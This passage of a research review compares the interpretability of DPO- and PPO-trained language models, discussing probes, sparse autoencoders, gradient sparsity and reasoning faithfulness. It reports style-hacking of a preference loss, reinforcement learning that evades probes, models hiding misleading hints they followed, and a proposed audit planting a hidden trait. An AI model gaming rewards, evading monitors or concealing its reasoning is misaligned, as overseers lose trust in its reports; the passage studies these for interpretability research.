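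Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that the shift could still be constant despite the poor agreement, because it might follow some other fixed direction. They also designed their additions so that the effect would vary with context, which might happen less in an ordinary DPO run. Their results still make it unlikely that one kind of fixed direction describes everything DPO can teach a model.

*Alignment may be localized*, a report on the website LessWrong, gives some support to the idea that a few directions account for most of the effect of preference training. Transferring a small group of middle-layer activations from an aligned model into its base model was enough to move the base model towards answers that people prefer. A simplified version that used only a few directions worked almost as well. The report covers preference-trained behaviour in widely used models, so it provides little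 evidence about DPO in particular.

### Style features and alignment features

A direction found with a toxicity probe is already labelled, but ordinary preference data reward many things at once, and nobody knows beforehand which directions will matter. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues tried to make the changes readable in *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) by forcing preference training to act through the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

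They froze Gemma 2 2B and 9B, both already tuned to follow instructions, and attached an existing SAE at one layer of each. They then trained a small network, called an adapter, to read the activation at each token and decide which features to turn up or down:

new activation = old activation + sum of (adjustment × feature direction).

Everything the adapter learns is an adjustment to a feature with a description. On average, it adjusted 95 features per token in the smaller model and 58 in the larger. Training used preference pairs from UltraFeedback and the SimPO loss.

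A language model sorted the features into categories by their descriptions. Style features concern presentation, such as Markdown, lists and punctuation. Alignment features concern ideas such as ethics, safety and honesty. In the smaller model, the adapter raised the proportion of active features about style by 155% and lowered the proportion about alignment by 44%. In the larger model, the style proportion rose by 256% and the alignment proportion fell by 54%.

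Ferrao and colleagues then switched off the adapter's adjustments to one category at a time, to see how much each contributed to the lower loss:

| SimPO loss | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| With the adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment adjustments off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style adjustments off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both off | 5.45 | 4.10 |

In the smaller model, the style adjustments account for well over half of the improvement and the alignment adjustments for about 1%. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the adapter learned to treat good presentation as a sign of quality, which they call style-hacking. The evidence for this is weaker in the larger model, where turning off the style adjustments removes only about a fifth of the improvement, and more than half remains with both categories off. Most of what that adapter learned therefore involved features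 the researchers had put in neither category.

The adapted models also performed poorly. The larger one answered 76% of the GSM8K maths problems correctly without the adapter and none with it. Its win rate in a test of general chat fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Ferrao and colleagues also trained adapters that could not adjust the style features. Models with these adapters did better on a test of truthfulness and recovered a little of the lost chat quality, with the larger model's win rate reaching 5.6%. This suggests that extreme style adjustments had caused some of the damage.

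These failures limit what we can learn from the experiment about ordinary preference training. Full fine-tuning with SimPO slightly raised the larger model's maths score, so it must have lowered the loss differently from the adapter. Ferrao and colleagues blame the collapse partly on SimPO's lack of a reference model, which DPO has, so DPO might not push style features as far. They didn't examine a model trained with DPO. The categories also depend on automatic descriptions and a classifier that agreed only moderately with human judgements.

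The finding about style still plausibly reflects the data. Sun and colleagues found that separately trained reward models also favour Markdown, so the tendency probably doesn't depend on the training method.

### Sparse gradients

An investigator would have less to explain if DPO changed only a small part of the network. It might, since Sasaki and Sato argue that a few preference pairs dominate the update and that each pair affects relatively few weights.

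DPO subtracts the rejected answer's gradient from the chosen one's, which cancels the gradients for any opening words the two answers share. The remaining gradient acts on the weights that distinguish the two answers. SFT has no rejected answer to subtract, so nothing cancels.

Sasaki and Sato measured DPO and SFT gradients in GPT-2 small and medium, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using 1,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. Between 91% and 95% of the entries in the DPO gradient were close to zero, compared with 4% to 20% in the SFT gradient.

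The contrast may be smaller than it looks. The DPO gradient includes the factor β, which is usually well below 1, and the SFT gradient doesn't. With β at 0.1, this alone would make every DPO entry ten times smaller, so more entries could count as "close to zero" under the same fixed cut-off. The researchers also measured the gradients at the start of training. A sparse gradient for each pair doesn't guarantee a sparse change overall, because thirteen pairs that each affected a different 8% of the weights would together affect all of them. The researchers note that the cancellation depends on words the two answers share, and may disappear when they share none.

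They also tracked which pairs kept contributing to training. After one pass through 1,000 pairs, the most influential tenth had about 12% of the total weight in Llama, barely above the 10% of an equal share. After three passes, the most influential tenth had 52% in Llama and 44% in Mistral. Influence became more concentrated, but about half of it still came from the other 900 pairs.

If each kind of preference changes its own small part of the network, developers should be able to train two models separately and add their changes together. Sasaki and Sato tried this with GPT-2 medium, training one copy on helpfulness and another on harmlessness. Combining the changes lowered the helpfulness score by 0.027 with DPO and by 0.110 with SFT. They had expected DPO to do better, but its loss was only four times smaller, whereas the predicted interference between the two tasks had been 17 times smaller.

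*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) gives another reason for caution. When the researchers used DPO to train models on one set of preferences after another, later training could weaken or strengthen what a model had learned before. This happened even though the updates were nearly at right angles to each other, which should prevent interference. The researchers trained only small add-on matrices, so full fine-tuning might behave differently, but their result suggests that changes in separate sets of weights can still affect the same behaviour.

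A sparse change in the weights is also compatible with the widespread activation changes that the toxicity studies found. Changing a few weights in an early layer alters the input to every later layer, so it can slightly alter the activation of almost every neuron there. An investigator might therefore have to trace a long chain of effects even if few weights changed.

### Whether the explanations are specific to DPO

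Researchers can now predict some of DPO's effects by understanding the network, most convincingly for toxicity. These predictions would support the claim that DPO produces more interpretable models only if the same methods explained less about PPO, but none of these experiments included a PPO-trained model.

Several of the explanations should also apply to PPO. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO's changes are small and widespread because of the KL penalty, which reward-model RLHF also uses. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* suggests that the same four groups of neurons may appear in models trained with SFT or RLHF. Sasaki and Sato set out partly to explain Mukherjee and colleagues' 2025 finding that reinforcement learning also changes only a small part of a network. But Sasaki and Sato's explanation relies on subtracting a rejected answer from a chosen one. PPO doesn't do this, so its sparse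 updates must have some other cause.

The amount of research on DPO is a poor guide to how interpretable its models are. Lee and colleagues say they chose DPO because it was easy to use and popular. Researchers who want to study preference training can start sooner with DPO than with PPO, so DPO could end up with more explanations even if the two kinds of model were equally hard to understand.

Repeating the toxicity experiment with PPO would be a good way to look for a difference. A team could train the same four models, using a reward model fitted to the same pairs, until their toxicity scores matched those of the DPO models. It could then patch the same 256 neurons and apply the same 1% shifts to see whether either intervention accounted for less of PPO's effect than of DPO's.

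## Are DPO-trained models easier to interpret than PPO-trained ones?

Two teams have examined the internals of both DPO-trained and PPO-trained models. Sinha and colleagues tested how well linear probes could recover preferences from the activations, and Zhang and colleagues compared the strength of the connections between a model's blocks. Neither team ran the toxicity experiment or found clear evidence that DPO makes a model easier to understand.

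### Reading preferences from the activations

Sinha and colleagues started from three small models that already followed instructions. They trained a copy of each with six methods on versions of UltraFeedback, then trained new probes on every layer of every model. A probe had to tell which of two answers the dataset marks as better. The highest accuracy at any layer, in per cent, was:

| Training | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
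|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.6 | 84.4 | 89.0 |
| DPO | 76.7 | 80.3 | 84.7 |
| ORPO | 76.9 | 78.6 | 85.4 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 84.7 | 89.0 |
| SimPO | 76.6 | 84.6 | 89.1 |
| GRPO | 81.8 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| KTO | 92.2 | 95.8 | 97.0 |

DPO lowered accuracy by about four points in Llama and Qwen and made no difference in SmolLM3. PPO made almost no difference in any model. Each figure comes from 10,000 pairs of answers, so the choice of pairs would usually shift it by less than a point. The table gives each model's best layer, so DPO can't simply have moved the information to another layer.

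This seems to count slightly against DPO, though PPO may have preserved the original activations because it barely trained the models. On MT-Bench, a chat test scored out of 10, neither DPO nor PPO changed any model's average by more than 0.14 points. Sinha and colleagues don't report how far each policy moved from its starting point. They also give results for only one trained model per combination, and two DPO runs might differ by several points.

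The training settings also varied between methods. PPO's learning rate was six times DPO's, and ORPO's was ten times. ORPO cut Llama's MT-Bench score from 6.33 to 2.12, so its low probe accuracy may only reflect damage to the model. PPO had a KL penalty and GRPO had none, which might explain why GRPO changed the activations more. In every case the researchers trained only small matrices added to the attention blocks (LoRA), and full fine-tuning might have different effects.

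The accuracy for KTO is suspiciously high. When Mohri and Zhong trained an eight-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, it ranked at most 79% of held-out pairs correctly, even when the answers were clearly different. A linear probe on a KTO model half that size reached 97%. Sinha and colleagues took the probe's pairs from the version of UltraFeedback that went with each method, so the pairs may have been easier to tell apart for some methods than for others.

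The probes may also have memorised examples. Every pair appears twice in the probes' data, the second time with its sign reversed, and a linear probe that has memorised one copy will usually classify the other correctly. The paper doesn't specify whether the split between training and test data kept both copies together. A control probe with random labels would have revealed any memorisation, but the researchers don't report one.

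Their explanation for the pattern has problems too. They suggest that DPO and ORPO make preferences harder to read because both methods treat each pair as a separate classification problem, whereas PPO, GRPO and SimPO improve the policy iteratively. But SimPO, like DPO, trains on stored pairs and never samples from the policy. In this study it also used the same version of the data and the same learning rate as DPO. They attribute KTO's high accuracy to a heavier penalty for bad answers, but their settings give good and bad answers equal weight.

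They also used crosscoders and concluded that DPO rotates features that the original and tuned models share. About 95% of the crosscoders' features had become inactive by the end of training. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, they counted a feature as belonging only to the tuned model if that model's share of the combined length was above 50%, although shared features should also have shares near 50%. For Llama, the crosscoder covered layers 12 to 14 after DPO and layers 10 to 12 after PPO, so some of the differences between DPO and PPO may be differences between layers.

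The researchers also trained SAEs on the tuned models, which could have shown whether DPO or PPO makes activations harder to break down into features, but their detailed results leave out PPO. After DPO, the SAEs reproduced the activations about as well as before in SmolLM3, slightly less well in Llama and better in Qwen.

### Comparing connections on maths problems

Zhang and colleagues used edge attribution patching on four pairs of public models with about seven billion parameters. Each pair was a model before and after further training. From each model's answers to maths problems, they calculated the average strength of the edges (the estimated effect of removing them) and the entropy of the strengths, which is higher when the strengths are more varied.

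They ran the analysis on different fractions of the answers. These are the results for the MATH benchmark using text equal to a tenth of the average answer length, together with each model's accuracy on that benchmark:

| Model pair | Further training | Average edge strength (× 10⁻⁴) | Entropy | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | PPO | 6.76 → 7.71 | 0.141 → 0.209 | 29.1% → 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | 11.0 → 13.1 | 0.172 → 0.247 | 46.2% → 52.6% |
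| Distilled Qwen | GRPO | 4.51 → 5.59 | 0.111 → 0.196 | 88.4% → 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | 6.95 → 6.90 | 0.160 → 0.134 | 75.7% → 82.6% |

Average strength rose by 14% after PPO and by 19% and 24% after GRPO, but fell by 1% after DPO. The contrast is less clear on other problems. On College Math, the change in DeepSeek-Math ranged from −6% to +2% after GRPO, depending on how much of each answer the researchers analysed, and from −5% to almost zero after DPO. On GSM8K, DPO raised entropy at every length.

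Only one pair used DPO, and its starting model and data differed from those of the other pairs, so the result could be due to DPO, the model or the data. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to DPO's reliance on stored answers, which they argue makes the model less likely to develop new pathways. But this pair used iterative DPO, so its training answers were generated more recently than in standard DPO. The PPO model also learned from a reward model that scores the steps of maths solutions, so the study provides little evidence about training on ordinary human preferences.

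Stronger edges don't seem to be necessary for better performance either. DPO raised MATH accuracy by 6.9 points with no increase in average edge strength, while PPO raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Zhang and colleagues argue that stronger pathways help cause the improvement. Their evidence is an experiment in which they trained a smaller model with a variant of GRPO at two sampling temperatures. At the lower temperature, the model's edges became stronger and it solved 51.2% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 36.5% at the higher one. But temperature changes what the model learns from, so it could affect edge strength and accuracy separately.

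One of their measurements does favour DPO. Researchers can explain a circuit more easily if it depends mainly on a few edges, and kurtosis is higher when a few edges are much stronger than the rest. In the same MATH analysis, kurtosis fell by 11% after DPO, by 32% after PPO, and by 38% and 28% after GRPO. DPO therefore spread the computation across edges less than the other methods did. This finding would be useful if it held for models with the same starting point, though kurtosis does not measure how many edges an accurate explanation would need.

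### Small updates are not peculiar to DPO

Sasaki and Sato argued that DPO affects relatively few weights because it subtracts one answer's gradient from another's. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found small updates with several other methods as well. They compared the weights of public models before and after training and counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001:

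| Training | Model | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tülu 3 8B | 81.4% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 70B | 95.2% |
| PPO | Mistral 7B, for maths | 80.8% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 68.5% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B | 76.9% |
| SimPO | Llama 3 8B | 86.5% |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | 96.0% |

The PPO model and the smaller DPO model are almost level. In contrast, SFT left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

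Mukherjee and colleagues think the main cause of sparse updates is how familiar the training answers are to the policy. PPO and GRPO train on the policy's own answers, and developers who use DPO often run SFT on similar answers first. Less than 8% of the weights stayed the same when DPO used unfamiliar answers, as it did for Zephyr 7B, compared with about 91% when SFT used correct answers the model had written itself. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made almost no difference to sparsity. Familiarity would explain why PPO makes sparse updates even though it doesn't subtract a rejected answer's gradient.

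Rounding may account for some of the sparsity. The models store each weight in a 16-bit format, in which neighbouring values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. A smaller change can disappear when the program saves the weight, so the changes from training with a low learning rate can look sparser than they were.

DPO and reinforcement learning also tend to change the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model with DPO from the same starting point as one trained with PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method. PRIME had also changed 59% of the weights that DPO changed, compared with 23% expected by chance.

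Even a sparse update leaves a lot to explain. DPO changed over three billion weights in the 70-billion-parameter model. In the models Mukherjee and colleagues checked, the changes were spread across almost every layer, and the change to a typical weight matrix could not be reduced to a few directions. Zhang and colleagues also analysed the Mistral and DeepSeek-Math models in the table, so average edge strength can rise even when most weights stay the same.

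### Why these measurements fall short of interpretability

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so probe accuracy alone doesn't establish how interpretable a model is. The four-point drop after DPO therefore doesn't show that the model became less interpretable.

A preference that a probe can read from the activations is still useful if the model relies on it. Researchers could test this by moving the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's answers change as predicted. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no such causal tests.

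A small change to a model does not necessarily make it easier to interpret. Training with a learning rate of zero changes nothing, so the model remains as hard to understand as it was before. A small change can also have a large effect on behaviour, as Lee and colleagues found when they made GPT-2 toxic again by altering seven neurons. To interpret a change, researchers must be able to describe it and predict its effects.

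### Keeping tools that already work

Small changes could still save researchers work. A team that has spent months labelling the features of an open model can reuse the labels on a tuned version if preference training leaves those features intact.

There is some evidence that interpretability tools made for the original model still work after DPO. DPO hardly changed the directions of GPT-2's neurons, so a list of the words each neuron promotes should remain valid. When Sinha and colleagues applied SAEs from the original models to the tuned versions, the feature with the highest average activation in each model family was still the highest after all six tuning methods. However, this result covers only one feature per family, and it held for PPO as well as DPO. It also isn't clear which SAE they used for Llama, because they followed feature number 15,132 but describe a dictionary of only 4,096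 features.

Reinforcement learning can also produce changes that are small enough to follow. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a single SAE on activations from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from checkpoints saved during its GRPO training on maths. Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that became stronger mostly concerned layout, such as breaks between steps and the marks around formulas.

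Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the original model's activations. The proportion of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to GRPO's 17.5%. They had therefore found a change they could describe and reproduce without DPO. But their SAE's training data included activations from the tuned checkpoints, so the experiment doesn't show whether an SAE trained only on the original model would have worked.

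Reused tools can also fail without any obvious sign, as the original Llama's SAEs did in the later layers of Sun and colleagues' reward models. Sinha and colleagues cite work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with automatic checks weakened or evaded probes even when behaviour seemed to improve. A team that reuses its tools has to check them on the tuned model, so it saves less time than it hoped.

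By this argument, the easier model to interpret is the one whose training changed the relevant features least, which could be the DPO model or the PPO model. Sinha and colleagues trained a new probe for each model, so their main results don't show how well an old probe would have worked.

### Comparing written reasoning with internal computation

Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran a better-matched comparison in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, though with GRPO instead of PPO. They started DPO and GRPO from the same three models, each with eight or nine billion parameters, and measured whether the reasoning a model writes before its answer matches the strategy it uses internally.

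One task used questions such as "Who is the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse?" A model may write that the spouse is Justin Bieber and then name his mother, but get the answer by a shortcut that doesn't involve him, so the researchers used a probe to look for the intermediate name in the activations. Other tasks tested whether a model's written reasoning mentioned a misleading hint it had followed, and whether the model used the steps it wrote down when multiplying two-digit numbers. Before training, the models scored between 0.45 and 0.76, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between the written reasoning and the probe.

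Hong and colleagues trained the models with a reward for correct answers and for agreement with the probe. DPO scored higher on agreement than GRPO in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. On the misleading hints, Qwen3 8B's score rose from 0.586 to 0.707 with DPO and to 0.624 with GRPO. DPO also did better in eight of nine combinations when the researchers measured agreement with tools they had not used in training.

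They tested whether the models had merely learned to satisfy the probe. In the multiplication task, they altered the intermediate results a model had written and checked whether the final answer changed. Among the examples where agreement had improved, the answer changed 29% of the time before training and 72% afterwards. At least some models had therefore started to rely on the steps they wrote.

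This result is encouraging for using DPO to train models towards a chosen measure of transparency. Ordinary preference training doesn't reward transparency, so the experiment doesn't show that DPO makes models more transparent by itself. Simple fine-tuning on answers that agreed with the probe beat both methods on the questions about relatives, which suggests that the choice of training examples can matter as much as the loss.

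### A fair test

To compare the methods fairly, a team would start every run from the same SFT checkpoint and use the same preference pairs for DPO and for training PPO's reward model. PPO would sample responses to the prompts from those pairs. All runs should either update the whole network or use LoRA with matrices of the same size.

The team should tune each method with the same computing budget, because the settings can change the result. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a test of whether models notice when researchers inject a concept into their activations, scored as the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. After DPO on a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the score was 14.4 points with β at 0.1 but −0.3 with β at 0.5. Testing only one of these settings could give a very misleading impression of DPO.

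The team would save checkpoints during each run and measure their answer quality and drift. Outside judges could rate quality, and the team could measure drift as the KL divergence from the starting model, estimated on newly sampled answers. The team would then compare DPO and PPO checkpoints with similar quality and drift. If it found none, it could compare models of equal quality and, separately, models with equal drift. DPO models might be easier to interpret than PPO models at equal drift but harder at equal quality if DPO needed more drift to reach the same quality.

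Running each method several times with different random seeds would show how much interpretability varies by chance. If two DPO models differ from each other as much as they differ from the PPO models, the choice of method has little effect. The team should also repeat any SAE training, since SAEs vary between runs.

A third group of models, trained by online DPO with labels from PPO's reward model, could help identify the cause of any difference between PPO and ordinary DPO. If these models resembled the PPO models, training on new answers would probably explain the difference. If they resembled the ordinary DPO models, the loss would be a more likely cause.

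The main measurements should be how well people perform the tasks they want interpretability for. In one task, investigators would study a model's internals and then predict which of two new answers the model is more likely to give. The pairs of answers should separate preferences that usually go together. Some models are easy to predict without studying their internals, so a second group would make the same predictions from samples of the model's output alone. The benefit of studying the internals is the difference in accuracy between the two groups.

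In another task, the team would plant a trait by adding preference pairs that reward it, such as recommending cast-iron pans whenever a user asks about cooking. Investigators would have to find the trait without knowing how the model was trained. Models trained with either method would need to show the trait about equally often. Otherwise, investigators might find it sooner in one model just because it is more obvious there. The test should include models with no planted trait, to count false alarms.

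The team would need many investigations to detect a moderate difference. Suppose investigators find the trait in 60% of PPO models and 75% of DPO models. The team would need about 150 independent investigations per method for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Automated investigators could make this affordable, but the team would need to check some of their work against people's.

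Investigators should also propose changes to the activations and predict their effects, which would test whether the explanations describe causes. They could also apply probes and SAEs from the starting checkpoint to each tuned model without retraining them, and measure the loss in accuracy.

Finally, the team should run the tasks under two conditions. In the first, investigators would have only the starting checkpoint and the finished policy, so any advantage would come from the policy itself. In the second, they would also have the preference pairs and everything training produced, including PPO's reward model. PPO might do better under the second condition even if its policies were no easier to understand.
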